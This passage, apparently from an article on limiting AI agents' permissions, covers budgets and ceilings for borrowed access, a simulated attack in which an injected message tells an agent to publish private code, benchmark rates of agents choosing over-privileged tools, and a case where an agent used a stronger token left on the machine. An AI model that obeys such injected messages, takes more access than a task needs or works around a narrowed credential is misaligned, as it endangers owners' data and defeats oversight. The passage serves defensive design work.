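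Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access to the code counts as 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together count as 12. If the agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for six more, the total is 93 units, including 12 added to the per-minute amounts. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would total 240.

In a second example, an attacker's message tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository a minute, but the ceiling prevents it from writing to a public one. After eight repositories, its remaining allowance is too small for another, and the owner receives a single request covering 22 more. These figures come from a small simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea.

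The ceiling and the budget hold even if the agent ignores the budget charges, but only if all its access goes through the issuer. Neither would limit access through a forgotten key on the machine. The budget limits how long an agent has a permission, but not how much damage it does in that time. With a multiplier of 3, one second of write access uses only 0.15 units, although a single write can destroy a file. The paper therefore recommends putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

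### A first test of visible costs

Nobody has yet tested the whole proposal, but in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing costs. They repeated Yang and colleagues' scenarios with eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The costs were fixed, and agents could ignore the labels. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the proposal. The table gives the results for the large open model Qwen3.5-397B.

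| Information given to the model | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| irrelevant labels (response times) | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| an instruction to use the fewest permissions | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| privilege labels and the instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

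The labels halved the rate that Yang and colleagues measure, but mostly because the model tried the other ordinary tools before moving to a powerful one. Using the powerful tool was still unnecessary, because an ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Combining the labels with an instruction to retry at the same level was most effective for this model, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, which is too often to rely on labels and instructions alone.

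The repeated test also shows that a model can rarely make over-privileged choices and still fail most tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of such choices without any help, at 1.5%, but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%. Results for small models may be less stable, since Llama-3.1-8B's rate of over-privileged choices was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the new one.

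### Failed tasks and too many approvals

Narrow permissions can make a task fail halfway through, or make the agent ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. The proposal for elastic least privilege cites Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless, but a person who approves almost everything may also approve the rare dangerous request.

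Tests of IAM-PolicyRefiner suggest that narrowing may cause few failures for routine jobs, but an agent whose tasks change every day is harder to plan for. A company can reduce approval prompts by letting a program automatically grant harmless additions within preset limits, and by asking people only about deletions, sensitive data and access to other identities. A missing permission to read an ordinary table usually just delays the agent, while an unnecessary permission to delete that table could lead to the loss of the company's data.

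A refusal can also lead an agent to look for another way to finish its task. At PocketOS, narrowing the agent's staging credential would not have protected the production database while the stronger Railway token was on the same machine. A company has to remove such tokens before it can rely on the narrower credential.
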